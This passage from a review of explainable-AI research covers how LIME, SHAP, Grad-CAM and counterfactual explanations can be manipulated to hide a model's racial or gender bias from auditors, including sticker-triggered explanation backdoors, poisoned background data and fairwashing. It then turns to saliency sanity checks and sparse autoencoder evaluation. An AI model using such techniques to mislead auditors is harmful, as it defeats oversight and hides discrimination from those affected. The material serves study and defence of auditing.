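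The result below chance is less surprising than it sounds, because the extra training had specifically pushed the most important pixels down the ranking, so an order based on the new heatmaps left them until late. The near-identical curves are stronger evidence, but they come from only one of the 24 networks. Partly disturbed photographs are also unlike anything in the training data, which makes any network's output on them harder to interpret. The swapped explanations, where a change in how the network reaches its predictions might matter most, did not go through this test.

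### Hiding race and gender from LIME and SHAP

Auditors without access to a model's weights can still use LIME or SHAP. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested whether a developer could mislead them as well. They started from classifiers that discriminated as crudely as possible, basing every decision on race or gender alone, and used three public datasets:

- COMPAS has records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, with a label for high or low risk of reoffending. The classifier used only race.
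- Communities and Crime describes 1,994 places in the United States. The classifier predicted violent crime from the racial make-up of the population.
- German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants, and the classifier used only gender.

LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial variants of a defendant's record, made by adding random noise or borrowing values from reference cases. The manipulation works because these variants often lie outside the data manifold. When Slack and colleagues plotted the COMPAS records and their LIME variants in two dimensions, the two groups were clearly separated.

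A model that can recognise the artificial variants can treat them differently. Slack and colleagues write the altered classifier as

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where f is the discriminatory rule and ψ is a harmless one. Real defendants get their decisions from f, while most of the answers that LIME and SHAP collect come from ψ, so the explanation mostly describes ψ.

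For COMPAS and for Communities and Crime, ψ used one or two invented features unrelated to race as decoys. For German Credit, the decoy was an existing feature, the size of the loan payments relative to income. On the held-out 10% of each dataset, Slack and colleagues counted how often the manipulation removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation, and how often the altered classifier made the same decision as the original.

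| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME misled, one decoy | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP misled, one decoy | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP misled, two decoys | 67% | 71% | not tested |
| Same decision as the original, LIME version | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same decision as the original, SHAP version | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The manipulation worked almost completely against LIME. In one COMPAS case, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the change and 0.0 after it, while the decoy's coefficient went from 0.0 to 0.42. The altered classifier made the same decision as the original on every held-out case, so it was just as discriminatory.

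SHAP was harder to mislead, especially with two decoys. The SHAP values for a prediction must add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. When no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP tends to spread the credit over several features, and race can rank first again.

The last row of the table shows that the SHAP versions did not keep all of the original's decisions. In German Credit, about 20 of the 100 held-out applicants received a different decision. An auditor who had the original classifier could run both on the same applicants and notice the differences.

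The changed decisions also complicate the claim that SHAP was wrong. Each one means that the altered classifier misclassified a real case as artificial and applied the harmless rule. The decoy determined that person's outcome, so SHAP was right to rank it first. About half of the defendants in COMPAS are African-American, so an unrelated decoy would agree with the racial rule about half the time by chance. The 9% of decisions that changed therefore suggest that the harmless rule decided roughly 18% of the real cases. The 84% success rate probably includes some accurate explanations.

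The manipulation still worked when Slack and colleagues varied the settings an auditor might choose. LIME's explanations stayed misleading when the researchers changed how it weights nearby points, and SHAP's stayed misleading with 5 or 15 groups of reference cases instead of 10. The choice of method mattered more. A classifier built to manipulate LIME's explanations did not manipulate SHAP's, while those built for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A developer trying to deceive an auditor would therefore benefit from knowing in advance which method the auditor will use.

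The bias in these classifiers was also unusually easy to detect without an explanation method. On COMPAS, the original rule labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk, and the LIME version made the same decisions, so counting outcomes by race would expose the bias. A real lender's bias would more likely be partial and mixed up with legitimate features such as income, which would make a count harder to interpret and an explanation more valuable. The experiments do not show how well the manipulation hides that kind of bias.

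### Cases where something besides the model changes

In several other studies, a manipulator misleads the recipient of an explanation by changing other things along with the model, or without changing the model. The table sorts these studies by what the manipulator changes.

| Case | Model | Input to be explained | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | First layer adjusted | Shifted by the same amount as all other inputs | None |
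| Explanation backdoor | Altered | Trigger added | None |
| Counterfactuals with a hidden discount | Altered | Small change for favoured people | None |
| Poisoned background data | Same | Same | Reference data for the explanation |
| Substituted explanation | Same | Same | A different explanation handed over |

**A constant shift.** Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added the same constant m to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it. If a unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, then replacing b with b − w·m gives

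w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b,

so everything after the first layer stays the same. They did this with a small network for handwritten digits. The original read black as 0 and white as 1, and the second version read black as −1 and white as 0. Both had an accuracy of 98.3%, and they gave the same output for every digit.

Gradient maps and guided backpropagation produced identical heatmaps for the two versions. Gradient times input did not, because multiplying by x + m instead of x adds m × ∂f/∂x to the result. This method always gives a feature with the value 0 a score of 0, so the black background scored 0 in the first version and the white strokes of the digit scored 0 in the second. The LRP heatmaps also changed. Integrated gradients changed when the baseline was all zeros, but not when it was a black image, because the value for black shifted by the same amount as the input.

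Both ways of encoding black and white are legitimate, so an ordinary choice in data preparation can change an explanation. Kindermans and colleagues also created a shift deliberately, deriving it from a hand-drawn cat faint enough for the digit to stay visible. The cat then appeared in the explanations from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients, the last of these now affected even with the black baseline. Pattern attribution was unaffected both times because its learned patterns compensate for the shift. They point out that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but would find the equivalent much harder to notice in a language or audio model.

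In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019), Viering, Wang and colleagues built a backdoor that changes only the explanation, and only when a trigger is present. They altered the weights and architecture of a VGG-16 network and tested it on the ImageNet validation set. On ordinary photographs, its Grad-CAM heatmaps matched the original network's. When they added three small smiley-face stickers to a photograph, the heatmap highlighted the stickers instead.

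The two networks had identical classification accuracy, at 71.592% on the ordinary photographs and 69.048% on those with stickers. Accuracy dropped because the stickers covered parts of the pictures. Other versions by Viering and colleagues returned the same heatmap for every photograph, either flat or showing a smiley face, which an auditor would soon notice. The backdoor is harder to find because an auditor who tests the network on photographs without the stickers sees only correct explanations.

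Someone other than the company that uses such a model may have manipulated it. Viering and colleagues note that many organisations have cloud services train their models or start from networks that others have published, and that an employee or intruder could also tamper with a model already in use. They add that Grad-CAM is not "broken", because it has proved useful for normally trained networks and its designers never meant it for manipulated ones. This is a reasonable defence of Grad-CAM, but it does not help users who cannot tell whether their network has been manipulated.

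Later backdoors also change the prediction. Baniecki and Biecek describe two that Noppel and colleagues developed. In a "red-herring" attack, the trigger causes a different prediction and an explanation that draws attention away from the cause. In a "full disguise", the prediction changes but the explanation stays the same. Unlike the other experiments in this section, both attacks use the explanation to hide a wrong prediction.

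Some lenders may explain a refusal with a counterfactual, a nearby version of the application that the model would accept. The distance between the two versions measures how much the applicant would have to change. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained networks for which these distances look equal between two groups. When someone adds a small, fixed change to the inputs of the favoured group, the distances for that group shrink.

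The experiments used the Communities and Crime data and four methods of finding counterfactuals. With Wachter's algorithm, the best known of the four, the average distance to the counterfactual was 35.68 for the protected group and 35.31 for the others. After the small change, the others' distance fell to 1.76, about a twentieth of what it had been. The other three methods gave smaller reductions, between 2.3-fold and 4.5-fold. With DiCE, one of these three, the distances were already unequal before the change, at 49.62 and 42.63, so an auditor might have become suspicious. The manipulated networks' accuracy stayed within 1% of that of normally trained networks.

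The input change acts as a trigger here, as the stickers do for the backdoor. It also resembles an input attack on an ordinary network, except that the developer built the weakness into this one.

**Poisoned background data.** SHAP's result depends partly on who chooses its reference cases, often called background data. For a linear model with weight wᵢ on feature i, the SHAP value is wᵢ times the difference between the person's value for that feature and the background average. If the background contains only men, sex gets a score of zero for every male applicant, however large its weight.

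Baniecki and Biecek, who have developed such attacks themselves, describe several that change the data used to explain a model and leave the model unchanged. One targeted a plot of how a model's predicted heart attack risk depends on a patient's sex. By altering three other features in the data, the attacker could make sex appear to matter either more or less than it did. Laberge and colleagues chose a biased sample of real cases as the background data for SHAP and kept it close to the full dataset to avoid detection. An auditor who lets the company supply the background data can be misled this way even when examining the exact model in use.

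*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) changes only the explanation, leaving the model and the data alone. The paper uses its title to mean giving the false impression that a model respects ethical values, such as fairness. In its scenario, a company explains an opaque model with a rule list, a short series of if–then rules that gives mostly the same decisions. Many different rule lists fit the model about equally well. The paper's software searches for one that matches the model closely but looks fairer, and the company presents that one.

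Aïvodji and colleagues measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. One model predicted which people in a US census earned over $50,000, with a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The other predicted reoffending in Florida, with a gap of 17 points by race. Both were random forests, which combine many decision trees. They picked the rule list that matched the model best from those with at most half the original gap.

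| | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the actual model | 13 points | 17 points |
| Gap in the rule list | 5.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Decisions that match the actual model | 90.8% | 74.8% |

A rule list that matched every decision would have the same fairness gap as the model. The improvement in fairness must therefore come from the cases where the rule list disagrees with the model, which made up one in four cases for reoffending. An auditor with the actual decisions could find these mismatches by applying the rules to the same people. The rules also matched the model slightly less well for people whose decisions had not been used to fit them, which is a problem for a company if more people ask for explanations later.

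Someone who asks only about their own case is in a weaker position. Aïvodji and colleagues also searched for a separate rule list for each of 2,634 women whom the income model had placed in the lower category. For every woman, they found a list that gave the correct decision in her case and had no gap among people similar to her. The mismatches were all in other people's decisions, which she would not normally see.

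They then ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence. Gender ranked second in the actual income model and last in the rule list. Both rankings may well have been correct, but nobody used the rule list to make decisions.

Baniecki and Biecek describe a similar arrangement by Merrer and Trédan, in which an online service makes biased decisions but returns explanations of a fairer model. Detecting the substitution from outside took an impractically large number of queries. They also mention a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people judged a model for bail decisions from different explanations, all of which closely matched its outputs. People trusted the model less when an explanation included race or gender, and more when it included features that seemed relevant to the task. There is little other evidence that such substitutions affect people's judgments as well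 as scores.

### How often this happens outside the laboratory

Altering a model can make its explanations misleading for a whole dataset, including data the manipulator never saw. This is a more serious problem than a manipulated input image, because the person who receives the explanation has no suspicious input to examine.

The success rates don't measure how common such manipulation is or how many developers would try it. A rate of 87.5% is the share of photographs on which researchers succeeded with a network they had altered themselves. None of these experiments examined a company's model for signs of tampering. Heo and colleagues expect the incentive to grow as complex networks spread, which is plausible but doesn't show that any company has manipulated a model this way.

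Counting actual cases of manipulation would be difficult even with access to deployed models, because most comparisons that would reveal it require the original model or the original decisions, and the developer controls both.

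## Experiments that randomise the model

Parameter insensitivity can occur without an attacker or a dishonest developer. Adebayo and colleagues tested for it by randomising the learned parameters of several networks and checking whether the explanations changed.

### Replacing the weights layer by layer

Their largest network was Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs. The others were small networks for images of handwritten digits and clothing. In the main test, they started with the top layer, which produces the class scores. They replaced its weights with random numbers, recomputed the explanations and compared them with the originals. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and carried on until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3.

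Another version of the experiment randomised a single layer and left the rest of the network as trained. If a map stays the same after a layer is randomised, it can't have depended on what that layer had learned.

Randomising the model's weights changed gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps, but it did not change maps from guided backpropagation or guided Grad-CAM in any of the networks, even when every weight was random. Randomising single layers gave similar results.

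Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. The correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps still marked much the same pixels as important, but whether a pixel counted for or against the class was now random. Someone looking at a heatmap of absolute values would probably not notice that the network no longer worked.

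The result for Grad-CAM also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, the structural similarity between its heatmaps before and after randomisation stayed about as high as for guided backpropagation, which failed the test. Adebayo and colleagues still count Grad-CAM as passing, because its heatmaps visibly changed.

### Training on false labels

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so nobody would normally want to explain its predictions. The network in the shuffled-label test has at least memorised its false labels. Adebayo and colleagues compared its explanations with those of a normally trained network on the same test images of digits and clothing.

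Gradient maps changed substantially, with or without SmoothGrad. Grad-CAM heatmaps also changed and broke into more patches. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. An analyst could easily have accepted them as explanations of a working network.

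Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a hospital randomly reassigned the diagnoses on its CT scans and trained a new network on the relabelled scans. If the explanations for the new network matched those for the original, they could not have explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

### The edge-detector comparison

An edge detector marks places where an image changes sharply, without using the network. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the explanations of three photographs and found that some of them looked very similar to it. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose explanations had barely changed when the weights were randomised. Multiplying a photograph by its edge map also produced an image that resembled some of the explanations.

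A picture that highlights the edges in an image is easily mistaken for an explanation of the model's decision. People expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline, so a picture of the outline seems to confirm that the network works properly.

A very small network helps to explain where the edges come from. It slides one 3-by-3 filter across a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform area they are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

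The resemblance alone would prove little, since a well-trained network might really rely on outlines. Stronger evidence is that the explanations still show the outlines after the network's trained weights are randomised.

### Signs, black pixels and the choice of measure

The first version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), made the broader claim that random and trained networks produce visually and quantitatively similar explanations. In a short reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent integrated gradients, argued that two choices in the analysis had caused the result for that method.

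One choice was to drop the signs. When Sundararajan and Taly kept them, the rank correlation for 50 handwritten digits fell to 0.0.

The other choice was to include the black pixels. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline. The baseline was black, and nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black too, so any two networks will agree on those pixels. This agreement is enough to produce a high rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation of more than 0.8 if half of their entries are set to zero in the same places.

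On the other pixels, the correlation without signs dropped sharply and levelled off at about 0.4. Even that overstates the agreement, because integrated gradients multiplies each accumulated gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is the same for both networks. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the image by two unrelated lists of random numbers, the results correlated at 0.424 on average, about as much as the attributions from the trained and random networks.

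The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which they say addresses these concerns, reports results both with and without the signs of the scores. It no longer describes integrated gradients as simply insensitive, but it keeps the warning about pictures. Sundararajan and Taly accept part of that warning, since people look at the heatmap, not the numbers. They recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. They also point out that the total of the scores shrinks towards zero as randomisation removes the network's training, and that rescaling every heatmap to the same range hides this.

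In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the role of the multiplication by leaving it out. On Inception, the maps then looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their structural similarity to the originals was about half that of ordinary integrated gradients. However, without the multiplication, the scores no longer add up to the change in the model's output. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM have no such multiplication in their final step, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues agree that these two methods fail for a different reason.

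They also ran the test on BERT, a language model, after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The explanations from both versions of integrated gradients changed almost completely, with a median similarity close to zero. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Positive and negative scores partly cancel, so the explanation shows no visible outline of the input. The same method can therefore look insensitive to the model's parameters on photographs but sensitive to them on text.

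The choice of measure can still reverse the conclusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a vision transformer and compared explanations of 28 images before and after. The maps from one method, RISE, had a cosine similarity of 0.999, which suggests no change. But their rank correlation was −0.076, and their top tenths overlapped by 9.6%, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth, nearly even maps. Only the maps from integrated gradients clearly changed on all four of the study's measures.

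### The choice of task

Even a perfect explanation method might return the same map for a trained and a random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. If a random network responds to the digit at all, its map will highlight the digit, and so will a correct map of the trained network. Many ImageNet photographs also have one object in the centre.

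They describe this as confounding: the task determines both what a network learns and what the test images look like. To remove it, they average the change in the explanation over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [h(fₜ, x) − h(f̃, x)] × P(t | x)

Here fₜ is a network trained on task t, f̃ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x comes from task t. The original test uses only the ordinary task for each set of images.

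They designed their own tasks so that the trained network had to use a particular part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from damaged ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to classify the digit and a second to classify the added shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In a third, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

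Guided backpropagation passed these tests. Its maps highlighted the digit for one network and the added shape for the other, and they differed from its maps for a random network. In the paired pictures, it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one. Plain gradient maps did the same, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

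Their evidence consists mainly of example pictures, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. It gives less support for using the method in ordinary cases. A photograph of a single bird, for example, is the kind of image for which the original test found no change, so a user can't tell from the map whether the network was trained.

How much the maps change can depend on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, and scored by eye how much the maps for 15 images changed, with 7 as the top score. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, integrated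 gradients scored 5 and guided backpropagation scored 1.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method, but guided backpropagation's results have a simpler explanation. The method differs from a plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 contains none, so the method's top score on that detector is a score for plain gradient maps.

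### What top-down randomisation leaves intact

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on tests that randomise the model. But when they blurred the 30 patches that a map ranked highest in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, those two methods were much better than gradient maps, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding patches that affected the prediction.

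Binder and colleagues acknowledge that this test is not fully reliable either, because blurred photographs are unlike normal ones. But it examines a trained network, whereas randomisation produces a network that nobody would use. They also identify two reasons why a good method might do badly on the randomisation test.

The first is that the similarity measures reward noise. The structural similarity of two patches A and B includes the factor

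(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and so is almost the whole factor. A random number generator would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient maps benefit from this too.

The second reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. The network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the random upper part. If φ does not respond to a patch of grass, f can't respond to it either, whatever g is. An accurate explanation must therefore give the grass a score near zero before and after randomisation. In VGG-16, LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish when all the layers above the twelfth were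 random.

Strong signals from φ also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights combine them. Binder and colleagues prove that the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of matching a positive contribution from the stronger one.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the originals. The network was behaving much as before, so its explanation should have stayed similar.

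They conclude that the test can indicate whether randomisation affects an explanation, but can't rank the methods that pass. This is convincing for the middle of the cascade but less relevant to the final step, where the lower layers were random too. Guided backpropagation still showed no change at that step, and noise can't account for that.

### Repairs to the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) designed two replacements. Both can randomise the network from the bottom up or all at once.

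Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) reduces the advantage that noise gives an explanation method by averaging the explanations of 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before comparing the trained and random networks. As expected, gradient maps and SmoothGrad did worse than before, while guided backpropagation's score hardly changed. The largest gap in structural similarity between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise of this kind therefore explains only a small part of the gap, unless much of the noise remains after averaging 50 copies.

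Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps at all. It measures how disordered each one is, using the entropy H of a histogram of its scores, and calculates

(H after randomisation − H before) / H before

A random network gives less certain predictions than a trained one, so Hedström and colleagues expect its explanations to be more disordered. A larger increase in disorder gives a better score. An explanation that is only noise should score about zero, because it is equally disordered before and after randomisation. However, an explanation could change completely and still be as disordered as before, so a faithful method could score poorly.

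On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above gradient maps and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. No method was best on every network and dataset. Random scores, included as a lower bound, sometimes did slightly better than LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, which is a reason to distrust small differences in the ranking.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were. A reliable test should give steady results after a trivial disturbance and different results after a destructive one. Over 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the average score out of 1 was 0.61 for the original test, 0.62 for the smooth version and 0.65 for the efficient one. One of the repaired versions scored highest in every combination, but the improvement was modest.

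Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the results. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied all three tests to Grad-CAM on three image networks and got scores at or near zero. On the original test, such scores mean the heatmaps changed almost completely, which is normally an excellent result, but the study attributes it to noise and concludes that the tests do not suit Grad-CAM. It also treats a low score on the efficient test as good, although Hedström and colleagues designed that test so that a high score is good.

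### Which verdicts survive

| Method | Original result | After the criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient maps | Changed | They depend on the weights, but noise flatters their scores |
| Grad-CAM | Changed, though structural similarity stayed high | It depends on the weights; its rank among other methods is uncertain |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs changed, outlines stayed | They depend on the weights, but an unsigned heatmap of a photograph mostly shows the photograph |
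| Guided backpropagation | No change | It can change when an image contains several objects; the failure stands for ordinary photographs |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | The failure stands |

Hedström and colleagues write that every method they tested passes the yes-or-no version of the test, because every explanation changed at least slightly. Passing therefore means little, since a map that shifts slightly when a network loses everything it has learned is of little use for finding out what the network learned. Researchers have also proved that methods which alter the backward pass can become nearly independent of a network's upper layers, so the failure of guided backpropagation is unlikely to be only an artefact of the test.

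Developers can also design a method to pass randomisation tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input and LRP. After randomisation or training on false labels, the outline of a bird or a handwritten 3 stayed visible with the original methods but largely disappeared with the modified ones. This removes a known fault, but it doesn't establish whether the new maps are right about a trained network.

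### The same test on language models

Many researchers who study language models want to know what the model represents internally, rather than which input words affected one prediction. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to split the list into separate features. It approximates the activations x as

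x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

where each dⱼ is a fixed direction and only a few of the amounts zⱼ are above zero for any one token. The encoder computes the amounts and the decoder holds the directions. There are many more directions than numbers in x, and researchers hope that each will match one concept.

To find out what a feature stands for, researchers usually have a second language model read the passages that activate the feature and write a short description. An automated score then measures how well a language model can predict from the description where the feature is active. A high score means the description fits the feature.

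In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, a public family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they made three random versions. One had new random weights throughout, one kept only the trained input and output word representations, and one was the Pythia model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token, with different noise each time a word appeared.

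The researchers scored 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the trained and random models about equally well in many settings. In the smallest model, however, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Earlier work on single-layer models had also found that such scores distinguished trained from random networks.

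Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In random models, most features responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they had become more abstract. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing about the word.

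In their tests on images, Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations of the trained and random networks directly, whereas Heap and colleagues mainly compared the explanations' quality scores, and found the scores insensitive to randomisation. An early title for Heap and colleagues' work was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title identifies the metrics as the problem, which fits the evidence better.

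SAE researchers seem to have reacted in much the same way. According to a post in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results as valid but attributed them partly to how the software scores descriptions. That is a reasonable defence of SAEs, but it implies that high scores are weak evidence that SAEs work.

### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

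Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE and kept the language model as trained. Their test therefore shows how much of an SAE's performance comes from what the SAE itself has learned, but not whether SAEs depend on the model.

They worked mainly with Google's language model Gemma-2-2B and trained three restricted kinds of SAE. The "frozen decoder" kept its random directions throughout training. The "frozen encoder" kept its random encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature becomes active. The "soft-frozen decoder" could adjust its directions, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. All other parameters were trained normally.

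Their summary compares these baselines with fully trained SAEs on four measures.

| Measure | Best-matching baseline reported | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of predictions from the feature's description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy in recognising a concept, such as sentiment, from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
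| Success in changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last measure uses edits such as moving Paris from France to Japan while its people still speak French.

An online summary of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs as "barely better than random baselines". This is too strong, because the closest matches generally come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations per layer, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. But a direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with almost any useful direction that training finds.

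On three of the four measures, one or both of the fully frozen versions did clearly worse. They reproduced 58% and 60% of the variation, compared with 85% for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on changing facts, and the frozen encoder scored 0.63, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7.

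SAEs with random parts came closest to trained SAEs on concept recognition. At one setting, the frozen decoder and the trained SAE both scored 0.70. Some of the 73,728 features will match a given concept by luck, so a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE all reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type, BatchTopK, found three of the 3,200. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, but TopK's results show that an SAE can find them.

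Defenders of SAEs do not appear to have published a direct reply. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs in general. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* supports this criticism. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, and found two of its other measures too unreliable to use.

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using random baselines in SAE research, which seems sensible. An SAE's score of 0.90 on a trained model is much more informative if the same procedure scores 0.60 on a random model than if it scores 0.88.

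### What a pass and a fail mean

A method that clearly fails is unsuitable for any task that depends on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues give the examples of debugging a model, finding unusual cases in the data and explaining the relationship between inputs and labels. The method might still help with a question about the architecture alone, since randomising the parameters doesn't change it.

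Even a faithful method can appear to fail unless the tester randomises the whole network, keeps the signs of the scores, leaves out pixels whose score is fixed in advance, and uses images for which a trained and an untrained network should get different explanations.

Passing the test proves much less, since a random number generator passes easily. Any method that passes will also pass with its ranking reversed, so that the most important pixel comes last. Reversing the rankings for both the trained and the random network leaves the correlation between them unchanged, so the reversed map gets the same result as the original. At most one of the two maps can be faithful, and the test can't show which, if either, is.

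Passing a randomisation test also does not protect against a developer who manipulates the model, as Grad-CAM shows. For a radiologist, a pass means only that the heatmap depends in some way on the network's training. Finding out whether the highlighted tissue led to the diagnosis requires a separate test on the trained network itself.

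## What theory says about the cause of each failure

The three failures have different mathematical causes. A small change to the input can greatly change an explanation because the model's score function is sharply curved. A developer can manipulate a model so that explanations hide how it works, because the training data leave much of its behaviour undetermined. Some explanation methods barely depend on a network's upper layers because their rules lose information as they work back from the output to the input.

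### Curvature and input fragility

When an attacker moves an input from x to x + δ, the gradient map changes from ∇f(x) to ∇f(x + δ), where ∇f stands for the list of partial derivatives. For a small δ, Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change as

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Its entry for features i and j measures how fast the slope for feature i changes as feature j changes. The formula applies the rule that change equals rate times distance to every slope at once. A linear model f(x) = w·x has the same slopes everywhere, so H is zero and no attack can alter its gradient map.

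The simplest model with curvature is a single unit, f(x) = g(w·x), where g is a smooth curve. Its gradient is g′(w·x) times w, and its Hessian is g″(w·x) times the table of products wᵢwⱼ. Dividing the change in a feature's score by the score itself gives

relative change = (w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

Ghorbani and colleagues assume that data preparation and training keep the lengths of the input vector x and the weight vector w roughly fixed, so the ratio of derivatives does not grow with the number of inputs. But w·δ, the shift in the unit's input caused by the perturbation δ, can grow with that number. If no feature may move by more than ε, the worst perturbation moves each one by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

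Suppose w has length 1 and its d weights are equal in size. Each weight is then 1/√d or −1/√d, and the worst shift is d × ε/√d = ε√d. With 100 inputs, that is 10ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the worst shift is about 388ε. If the signs of the perturbation are random, most of the terms cancel and the typical shift is about ε, however many inputs there are.

This helps to explain why deliberate attacks were much more effective than random noise. It also fits the finding that CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs, because their 3,072 inputs give a factor of only about 55. The two experiments used different networks, though, so the number of inputs may not be the only reason. The growth also depends on many inputs having some weight. If one input had all the weight, the worst shift would be ε for any number of inputs.

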